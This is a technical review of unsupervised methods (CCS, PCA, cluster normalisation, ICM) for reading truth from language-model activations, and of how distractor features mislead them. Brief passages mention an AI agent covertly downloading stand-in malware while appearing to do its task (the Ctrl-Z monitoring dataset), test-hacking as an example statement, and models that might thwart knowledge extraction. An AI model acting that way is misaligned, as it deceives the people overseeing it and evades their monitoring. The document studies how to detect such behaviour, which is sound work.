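Much of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. The simpler method, which uses only the top principal component of the differences within pairs (the direction along which they vary most), averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes it as roughly 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. This slightly overstates the simpler method's relative performance, because guessing would score 50%, and measured from that baseline it achieved about 95% of CCS's gain.

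The averages also hide differences between models. The simpler method was 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa, 3.3 points worse on UnifiedQA, and 12.3 points worse on T0, which the averages exclude. But a third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters, beat CCS on T0 by 1.4 points, so the consistency loss wasn't essential there either.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* found similar results with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, principal components and a standard clustering method often matched or outperformed CCS, and their results depended less on the random start. CCS and the top principal component also gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. For example, independent methods that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of yes/no questions.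 The paper takes this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. On its own, the agreement is weak evidence, because any two methods that read the same activations are likely to fail on some of the same hard questions.

The simpler method doesn't ignore consistency altogether, either. If s and t are the raw scores of the two statements in a pair, the variance of their difference is

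Var(s − t) = Var(s) + Var(t) − 2 Cov(s, t).

The first two terms are large when the scores are spread out, much as the confidence loss is low when scores are extreme. The last term, including its minus sign, is large when s and t move in opposite directions, as the consistency loss requires. The two methods are therefore more similar than their descriptions suggest.

But a large spread can outweigh a lack of consistency. Suppose along the direction for truth, s and t each have variance 1 and are exact opposites, so their difference has variance 4. Along another direction, each has variance 9 and their correlation is 0.7, so the two scores usually rise and fall together. The variance of their difference is still 9 + 9 − 12.6 = 5.4, which is larger than 4, so the simpler method picks this direction instead of truth.

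Schouten and Bloem found a similar problem in Llama-2-7B. They read the activations at the answer or at the full stop after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the CCS figures are medians of 30 runs.

| Dataset | Top component, at the answer | CCS, at the answer | Top component, at the full stop | CCS, at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 56 | 92 |
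| Countries of cities | 99 | 99 | 51 | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 53 | 93 |

At the full stop, later components still tracked truth. The second was 97% accurate for cities and 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate for comparisons. CCS's loss can therefore make a large difference when truth is salient but another feature varies more.

### Twenty directions, perhaps one feature

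On datasets where CCS works well, other directions work well too. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly across the 20. For UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so the post concludes that it would take at least 20 bits of information to find the one that represents the model's beliefs.

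Burns disagreed, because different directions may still give the same answers. Suppose each activation is a list of 20 numbers, all 1 for true statements and all −1 for false ones. Each number then separates true from false perfectly, which gives 20 directions at right angles that all track a single feature. The differences between these solutions would be harmless for identifiability.

Burns found support for this view in another experiment from the same work, which removed one direction from all the activations, the one running from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50%, which Burns took as a sign that the model has just one truth-like feature. But another commenter built artificial data with two independent dimensions that each helped to predict the label, and removing the same kind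 of direction again left nothing for a linear probe to find. So the experiment can't distinguish one feature from several. A better test would be whether the 20 probes answer the same new questions differently, especially questions where truth and common opinion differ.

On datasets where CCS was accurate, runs with different random starts also found roughly the same direction. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes a cosine similarity of 0.4 as quite large for activations of this size. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.03. The loss alone doesn't favour one direction so strongly, so this again points to an inductive bias in how training chooses among the good directions.

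### Why the confidence loss does most of the work

Schouten and Bloem traced much of this bias to the confidence loss, which in their tests did far better on its own than the consistency loss did. To stop the consistency loss from settling on scores of 0.5, they fixed the length of θ so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and removed directions along which the training activations don't vary. Such directions always exist when there are fewer activations than dimensions. The table shows average accuracy over the random starts.

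| Dataset | Both losses (%) | Confidence alone (%) | Consistency alone (%) | Consistency alone, with both fixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Countries of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

The confidence loss alone averages 93.8%, compared with 95.6% for both losses and 65.4% for the consistency loss alone. With the fixes, the consistency loss alone averages 64.4%, so the confidence loss must do more than stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5.

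The confidence loss also steers the probe towards directions with high variance. If θ has a fixed length, the probe can make its scores more extreme only by pointing in a direction along which the activations are more spread out. On the film reviews, directions trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations, whereas directions trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no overlap with the first few components.

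### Relative contrast consistency

The consistency loss performs poorly on its own because it measures consistency in absolute terms. Canavan and colleagues say it is lowest when the two activations in a pair are equal and opposite along the probe's direction. Two scores close to zero nearly meet this condition whatever their signs. For example, raw scores of 0.01 each become probabilities of about 0.5025, with a consistency loss of 0.000025. Raw scores of 3 and −2 become about 0.95 and 0.12, with a loss of about 0.005. The second pair's loss is about 200 times higher, even though only that pair distinguishes the two statements.

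Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative contrast consistency, which means that the sum of the two scores is small compared with the scores themselves. One way to measure it is

R = Σ(sᵢ + tᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ² + tᵢ²),

where both sums run over all pairs. R is 0 if the scores in each pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are identical. In the example, the scores of 0.01 and 0.01 have R = 2, and those of 3 and −2 have R = 1/13, or about 0.08.

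This turns the search into an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution and needs no random start. Put the centred "yes" activations in the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the "no" activations in the rows of X⁻. Let C = X⁺ + X⁻, and let X contain the rows of both. The directions to consider are the solutions of

CᵀCθ = λXᵀXθ,

and the eigenvalue λ of each solution is its value of R. A second version uses a difference instead of a ratio:

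(CᵀC − XᵀX)θ = λθ.

For a θ of length 1, this eigenvalue is

λ = Σ(sᵢ + tᵢ)² − Σ(sᵢ² + tᵢ²) = 2Σsᵢtᵢ.

It is most negative when the two scores in each pair are large and have opposite signs, so this version still somewhat favors directions with high variance.

Neither version can identify truth by consistency alone. If there are at least 2n − 2 dimensions, the earlier argument gives a direction with tᵢ = −sᵢ for every set of answers except all "yes" and all "no". All of these directions have R = 0, so the ratio can't distinguish between them. The difference version can, but it selects the direction with the greatest spread, so it again favors salience.

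In tests on nine datasets, both versions were about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS gave reliable results. On the other datasets, their accuracy usually fell between CCS's best and worst runs. On SNLI, for example, where CCS's results depended heavily on its random start, the difference version scored 82% and the ratio version 73%.

### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

Solving an eigenproblem gives a set of directions and a measure of how contrast-consistent each one is. If the pairs differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger in magnitude than the others. This was true for Amazon reviews, but on SNLI several eigenvalues were similar in magnitude, so the pairs probably differed in more than one feature. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS's results were less reliable.

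Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The first direction tracked pleasantness instead of truth. After "The host served dinner to his guests", it gave the answer that the guests went hungry a score of 3.2 and the answer that they were gracious a score of −2.3. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS runs. Schouten and Bloem could identify the two candidates from the eigenvalues, but they needed labels to tell which one tracked truth.

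They also used the method to look for several features deliberately. They wrote four statements about each city, saying that it was or was not in the correct country, and that it was or was not in an incorrect one. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second depended on whether the statement would be true without the word "not", and the third on whether it contained "not". The first two features always agree on statements without "not", so testing a probe only on those statements couldn't reveal which of the two it had learned. A probe that had learned the second would get every statement with "not" wrong.

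## What do label-free methods find when another feature is more prominent than truth?

The CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other yes/no features, so what a probe learns depends largely on which features are salient in the activations. Researchers have tested this by adding a feature unrelated to the correct answers and checking whether the probes learn it.

### "Banana" or "Shed"

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes a test with film reviews. The researchers wrote a contrast pair for each review, then added the same randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", to both statements. They ran each label-free method from 50 random starts on activations from Chinchilla.

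Without "Banana" or "Shed" added to the reviews, CCS, principal components and clustering all classified them accurately. With the words added, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Principal components and clustering now separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. A substantial number of CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, and only the random initialization determined which ones did. The activations still contained the information needed to classify the reviews, since a probe trained with labels could find it.

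As in the earlier example of questions about animals, a word shared by both statements can mislead a probe if the activations also reflect how that word combines with each statement's ending. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* suggests that models may represent such combinations. For example, one number in the activation might be 1 when a statement combines "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

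| Review | Statement ending in "positive" | Statement ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| With "Banana" | 1 | −1 |
| With "Shed" | −1 | 1 |

A probe that uses this number gives confident, opposite scores to the two members of every pair. It classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative. CCS normally subtracts the group averages, but this doesn't remove the number because it averages zero in both columns.

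The methods didn't always find the added word instead of the correct answer. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the correct answer was more salient than the added word, and principal components usually found the correct answer. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The added word also had a weaker effect in T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions.

### A character's stated opinion

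A second test replaced "Banana" with somebody's opinion, which is more common in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after each review gave Alice's opinion of whether it was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The statements in the contrast pair then ended with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative".

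All the label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Mentioning the opinion once was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similar result in T5-FLAN-XXL.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* points out that the probes may only detect whether two words match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the statement that ends in "positive" repeats Alice's word, and the statement that ends in "negative" doesn't. Exactly one statement in every pair contains a match, so a probe that detects matches achieves the lowest possible loss and always gives Alice's answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the probes do this or read Alice's beliefs from the activations.

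### An opinion that Alice never states

Another test made Alice's opinion implicit. Each prompt contained three examples of Alice choosing between two topics for a short text, followed by a new text and two choices. In one version, Alice answered all the examples correctly. In the other, she gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid saying "company". Half of the new texts were about companies.

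Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give on the company texts, while doing well on the other texts. The probes couldn't have copied her answer from the prompt, because she hadn't yet answered the new question. Principal components and clustering still gave mostly correct answers.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated this test on three smaller models and did not reproduce the effect. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate and none predicted Alice's opinion. The paper suggests that a model with 7 billion parameters represents her opinion less clearly than Chinchilla, which has 70 billion.

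Mistral's own answers did follow Alice. Their accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%, while the top principal component was 100% accurate on the same texts. So a label-free method can find the right answer when the model's output is usually wrong, as Burns and colleagues had hoped, but only if the right answer is the more prominent feature.

### Ordinary changes to the prompt

Results also depend on wording that a researcher might choose without meaning to distract the probe. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions, and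 presented the text that followed as the professor's responses.

With Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly on the default prompt and better on the other two. The differences were less systematic in other models. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B on another dataset of true and false claims. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

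| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contained the relevant information each time. The instructions probably made truth more prominent, and so easier to find without labels. Measuring which prompt gives the highest accuracy requires labels, so a researcher without them has no principled way to choose.

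An earlier conversation can affect the results even more than the wording of the question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general facts. After a long role-play conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance, even on general facts such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The model still answered about 95% of such questions correctly, and probes trained with labels still worked on them, so the knowledge was still available.

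Labels didn't prevent every failure. In one conversation, the model's character described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, the labelled probes also tended to score false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false. The model's own accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero. The effect was much weaker after a clearly fictional story and stronger in larger models than in the smallest one tested.

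### Removing the distractor before the search

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a remedy called cluster normalisation:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from the "positive" ones and the average "negative" activation from the "negative" ones, and rescale each group.
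4. Train CCS or another label-free method on the result.

In the "Banana" example, a successful clustering puts the "Banana" reviews in one cluster and the "Shed" reviews in another. The distractor has the value 1 for every "positive" statement in the "Banana" cluster, so subtracting the average leaves zero. A number that tracks truth still varies after the subtraction, because about half of those statements are true and half are false.

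The clustering uses each pair's average so that it won't separate the pairs by their correct answers. One statement in each pair is true and the other is false, so truth should cancel out. This assumes that the average contains no information about which answer is right. According to the paper, this is true in practice but may need further study.

The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B. Probes trained with labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's stated opinion.

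| Added feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 |

Cluster normalisation usually helped in five other models too, but it made the probes for Phi-2 worse in the opinion test. It had almost no effect on the differences between the default, literal and professor prompts, where there was no added feature to remove.

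The subtraction also works only if the distractor is unrelated to the answer. If Alice were always right, every "positive" statement in the cluster where Alice says "positive" would be true, and subtracting the average would remove truth as well. Alice's opinions were random in these tests, but a real expert's opinions are usually related to the correct answer.

### Tests closer to real data

A researcher who saw "Banana" in a dataset could delete it. Canavan and colleagues were more concerned with features people might not notice. They tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. None of the methods let the model write out its reasoning.

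- **Prompting** compares how probable the model makes "true" and "false". Some prompts include other questions with labels, which may be random or may come from the model's own earlier answers. Repeatedly feeding the model's answers back into the prompt is called bootstrapping.
- **Label-free probes** include CCS and the top principal component.
- **Easy-to-hard generalisation** trains a probe with labels on an easy task, here comparing two numbers, and applies it to a harder one.

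The researchers used known answers to choose the layer for the probes. They also used them to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true", as in earlier tests of CCS. The results therefore somewhat overstate how well label-free probes would work without known answers.

Canavan and colleagues' first test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each question came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was better. The researchers altered a randomly chosen solution by adding a statement that a professor agreed with its answer, adding extra punctuation, or rewriting it in the past or future tense.

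The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. With extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with a change of tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to opinions being more salient to the model than punctuation, and punctuation more than tense. A professor's opinion is also normally good evidence, so some of the drop may come from the model changing its answer rather than from the method picking the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues also found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or principal components on this test.

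### Political leaning instead of accuracy

The features in the next two tests occurred naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. The question in the prompt was either whether a statement was factually correct or whether it was left-wing.

Every method's predictions matched the labels for political leaning better than those for accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning, and most methods' predictions still did when it asked about accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true. That would explain why the predictions matched the accuracy labels poorly, but not why they followed political leaning.

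Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Putting a clear question in the prompt that produces the activations therefore doesn't ensure that a method's predictions will answer that question.

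### Unbalanced training sets

CCS needs balanced data, but someone searching for rare failures can't balance the data without already knowing where the failures are. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100% and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

CCS and principal components did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. In theory, both extremes should cause the same problem, since subtracting the group averages removes truth when all the correct answers are the same. Canavan and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how plausible they look, which would leave some useful variation after the subtraction, but the experiments don't test this.

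A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, contains sequences of ten commands that an AI agent gave to a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do an assigned task. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores better than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.87. That probe wasn't trained on any command sequences, so their balance couldn't affect it. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

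Many scores on Ctrl-Z were low even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to salient features such as length. The dataset also has a flaw that could let a probe partly separate safe sequences from malicious ones without detecting anything malicious. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but no steps in the malicious ones.

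### Questions without a right answer

A good method should also give uncertain scores to questions that the model can't answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims (claims about what people or governments ought to do). Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims somewhere in between.

They measured this with relative confidence, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences among the mathematics scores. If G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political scores, and μ for an average, then

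relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Suppose half of the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1, so that their variance is 1.

| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 3 | 18% |

In the middle row, the method's confidence is as high for political claims as for mathematical ones. In the bottom row, the method mainly separates political claims from mathematical ones.

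Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS mostly separated the two datasets, while bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that few real datasets would mix such different material, which made a failure like CCS's more likely. A single dataset with a few ambiguous questions wouldn't have that division, but a method could still fail the way bootstrapped prompting did.

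### Ensembles and easy labels

If truth isn't the most salient feature, it may still be among the most salient ones. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components, and tried two ways to weight the scores.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing group on more than half of the examples and −1 if it doesn't, which stops reversed probes from cancelling the others out. This approach needs no labels, but if most of the probes follow political leaning, the consensus will too.

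The alternative is to give more weight to probes that do well on the easy number comparisons. Each weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. The labels can exclude a probe that tracks toxicity, for example, unless toxicity also helps with comparing numbers.

On LIAR, ensembles of principal components were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning more closely than accuracy, but they brought no similar improvement on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes to give each the same spread of scores, which might have stopped the most salient features from dominating, but this lowered accuracy on GSM8K with the professor's opinion.

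They also trained probes on a combined loss, using the CCS loss for the unlabelled hard questions and a supervised loss for the labelled easy ones. The hard questions should show which features matter in the task, and the easy labels should rule out the irrelevant ones. This helped only sometimes. On the mostly safe Ctrl-Z data, only the probe trained on easy labels alone exceeded 0.75, so adding the CCS loss seems to have made the probe worse.

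These tests don't cover methods that retrain the whole model, methods with richer consistency conditions than CCS's, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract what they know.

### Failures that nobody notices

In all these experiments, researchers found the failures by comparing predictions with known answers. Someone who uses a label-free method because there are no known answers can't do this, but they can still check whether different runs agree and whether different methods agree.

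With "Banana" and "Shed", the first check would have raised suspicion, because CCS probes from different random starts gave different results. With Alice's stated opinion, the same check would have been falsely reassuring, because the CCS probes no longer split into two groups. Comparing methods would also have been falsely reassuring, because CCS, principal components and clustering had all found Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

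Standard benchmarks may not reveal in advance that a label-free method will find a more prominent feature instead of truth. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that very simple methods do almost as well as correct labels on some of these benchmarks. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two responses is better, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a percentage point of prompts with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, random labels scored about 61% and correct labels about 68%. These datasets are roughly balanced, have clear answers and contain no feature more prominent than truth, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on data without those advantages.

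Failure can also begin partway through training. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on labels that the models kept updating, accuracy on large training sets sometimes fell to 50–55% within one or two passes. The labels also got worse when the researchers tried to reproduce internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that can be predicted from one another. They considered it unfair to report only the accuracy before the collapse, because a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

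Newer benchmarks can still hide the risk of reading a CCS probe backwards. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which tests methods for detecting false or invented model output, uses its training labels to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

Where people can check some answers, a small labelled sample would catch many of these failures. If a probe follows an unrelated feature and is right only half the time, 20 known answers will usually show that something is wrong. Rare events need a larger sample. If 1% of an agent's actions are malicious, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none, and a sample needs about 300 actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. People must also be able to recognise a malicious action when they see it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, where a method's failures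 could go undetected until the consequences were catastrophic.

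## Does requiring labels to predict one another work better?

The CCS loss treats each question separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which scores a whole set of labels at once. It looks for labels that a language model can predict from one another. For example, given "5 + 7 = 12" marked true and "9 + 4 = 15" marked false, a model can predict that "8 + 6 = 14" should be marked true. If the labels were random, the first two would not help the model predict the third.

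### Scoring a set of labels

To score a set of labelled claims, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims).

Here D is the whole set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The total, called mutual predictability, is zero if the model gives every hidden label probability 1 and negative otherwise.

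A set that marks every claim "true" also scores well, because a model that has seen only "true" will guess "true" again. ICM therefore counts the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule. In mathematics, two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. In comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. If I(D) is the number of violations, the full score is

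U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

### Four statements about honesty

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

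Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the job. There are 16 ways to mark the statements true or false. Requiring exactly one true statement in each opposing pair leaves four of these ways, which differ in how they mark statements 2 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities to show how mutual predictability ranks these four, counting only statements 2 and 4.

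| Statement 2 | Statement 4 | Probability the model gives the combination | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 60% | −0.31 |
| False | False | 20% | −0.81 |
| True | False | 10% | −3.04 |
| False | True | 10% | −3.04 |

In the first row, for instance, the model assigns each label a probability of 0.6 / 0.7 = 86% given the other label, and 2 log 0.86 is about −0.31.

The last two rows score badly because they approve of honesty in one case and dishonesty in the other. The first two rows each apply one standard throughout, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the first. The first row scores higher because the model has learned from human writing that people usually consider honesty harmless. CCS has no similar way to break the tie. ICM needs no labels for the task, but it relies on outside information that the model learned in pretraining, its initial training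 on large amounts of text.

### Searching for the best set

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't score them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any violations of the logical rule.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with labelled ones are more likely to come up.
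3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
4. If the new label breaks a rule, try the permitted combinations for the conflicting claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises U. If it changes U by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability e^(Δ/T).
6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 1.8 by the hundredth step. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 96%, and the label doesn't help predict any others. Under the published formula with α = 50, adding this label lowers the score by about 2. ICM would accept it 82% of the time at the start and 32% of the time at step 100. A label with a probability of 60% would lower the score by about 26, so ICM would accept it 8% of the time at the start and almost never at step 100. The search therefore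 tends to label easy claims first, and these serve as examples for harder ones.

Developers can use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them, which means training it further.

### Results on standard tests

The researchers tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to GSM8K math problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA's misleading questions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two Alpaca responses, and deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the rest. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each kind of label, except for CCS, which trains only a probe. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes over ten samples from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model.

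| Task | Correct labels (%) | Human labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) | ICM (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM came within about one percentage point of correct labels on the three tasks that allow the comparison. It did far better than CCS, even though the researchers used the test answers to pick CCS's best layer and direction. Some of that difference may arise because ICM fine-tunes the whole model, while CCS reads the model's activations with a linear probe.

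On Alpaca, ICM's advantage over human labels may partly reflect noise in those labels. Each human label came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes among four people. A model trained on many people's opinions may predict the majority view better than one annotator does.

Predicting an author's gender is a useful test because models do it much better than people, and the bloggers reported their own gender, so the answers are known. Five annotators were right on 60% of test pairs. ICM reached almost 80% without using their judgements, so its accuracy isn't limited to what human labellers can achieve.

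### An assistant trained without human preference labels

The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Hundreds of real conversations with an assistant would not fit in one prompt, so the researchers changed the method. The model first labelled all the data. The researchers then divided the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the most confident one. This version keeps the idea of mutual predictability but drops the annealing search, so its results provide little evidence about how well the search works.

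They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way and used them to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then trained an assistant on those scores over 250,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, and trained a second assistant using a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. A Claude 4 Opus reward model rated the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

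The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM version, which scored 79% on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models barely beat guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. The Opus model that compared the assistants was also a production reward model, so the evaluation probably depended on human preferences even though ICM's training labels did not.

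*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) reports an earlier experiment in which a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with ICM beat one trained with human supervision, as judged by another Claude model. The paper adds that people still have to describe the task or write a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, because ICM gives limited control over how the model behaves.

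### Poems about the sun

ICM fails when the model has no way to guess what people want. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a private preference for poems that mention the sun. They gave a Llama model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked which was better. The sun poem always counted as correct, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The sun rule is coherent, and a model could easily learn it from a few examples. But nothing in the task suggested this rule, and the model's existing concept of a good poem did not favor the sun poems.

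### What each part contributes

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also tests ICM without its logical rule. On Alpaca, the search then almost always gave every comparison the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was only moderately lower. Across tasks, the best runs were often as good as before, but results varied more. The rule therefore mainly prevents collapse. A similar collapse occurred when a model trained on its own majority answers learned to give every problem the same answer.

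When the search started with all its initial labels wrong, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of the early mistakes. A fully reversed set of labels can also be quite coherent, as the honesty example shows, but what the model learned in pretraining was strong enough to move the search toward the correct labels.

Another test compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Training on ICM's labels gave better results, so the model wasn't ignoring every kind of error. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, some of their errors are probably ones the model would make anyway. Training on such errors does little additional damage, but it can't correct the model either.

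### Simpler methods do almost as well

ICM requires a lot of computation, because judging one proposed label means recalculating the probability of every label already in the set. The total work grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. They looked for methods that share some of ICM's components but need less computation.

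The most successful method was consistent bootstrapping. It repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back into its prompts as examples, starting with eight examples, half marked "true" and half "false". After each round, a simple procedure removes contradictions by keeping the most confident answer. The method does not directly maximise mutual predictability, but choosing each label based partly on earlier ones may still raise it.

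Shrivastava and colleagues compared a model given no examples or training with one given correct labels, and measured how much of the gap between them each method closed.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting (%) | Gap closed by fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93 | 62–96 |
| Consistent bootstrapping | 83–100 | 91–99 |

Even randomly labelled examples help, because they show the model what the task is and how to format an answer. Using only the most confident predictions as examples added little when there were several rounds, so labelling easy claims first may matter less than ICM's design suggests.

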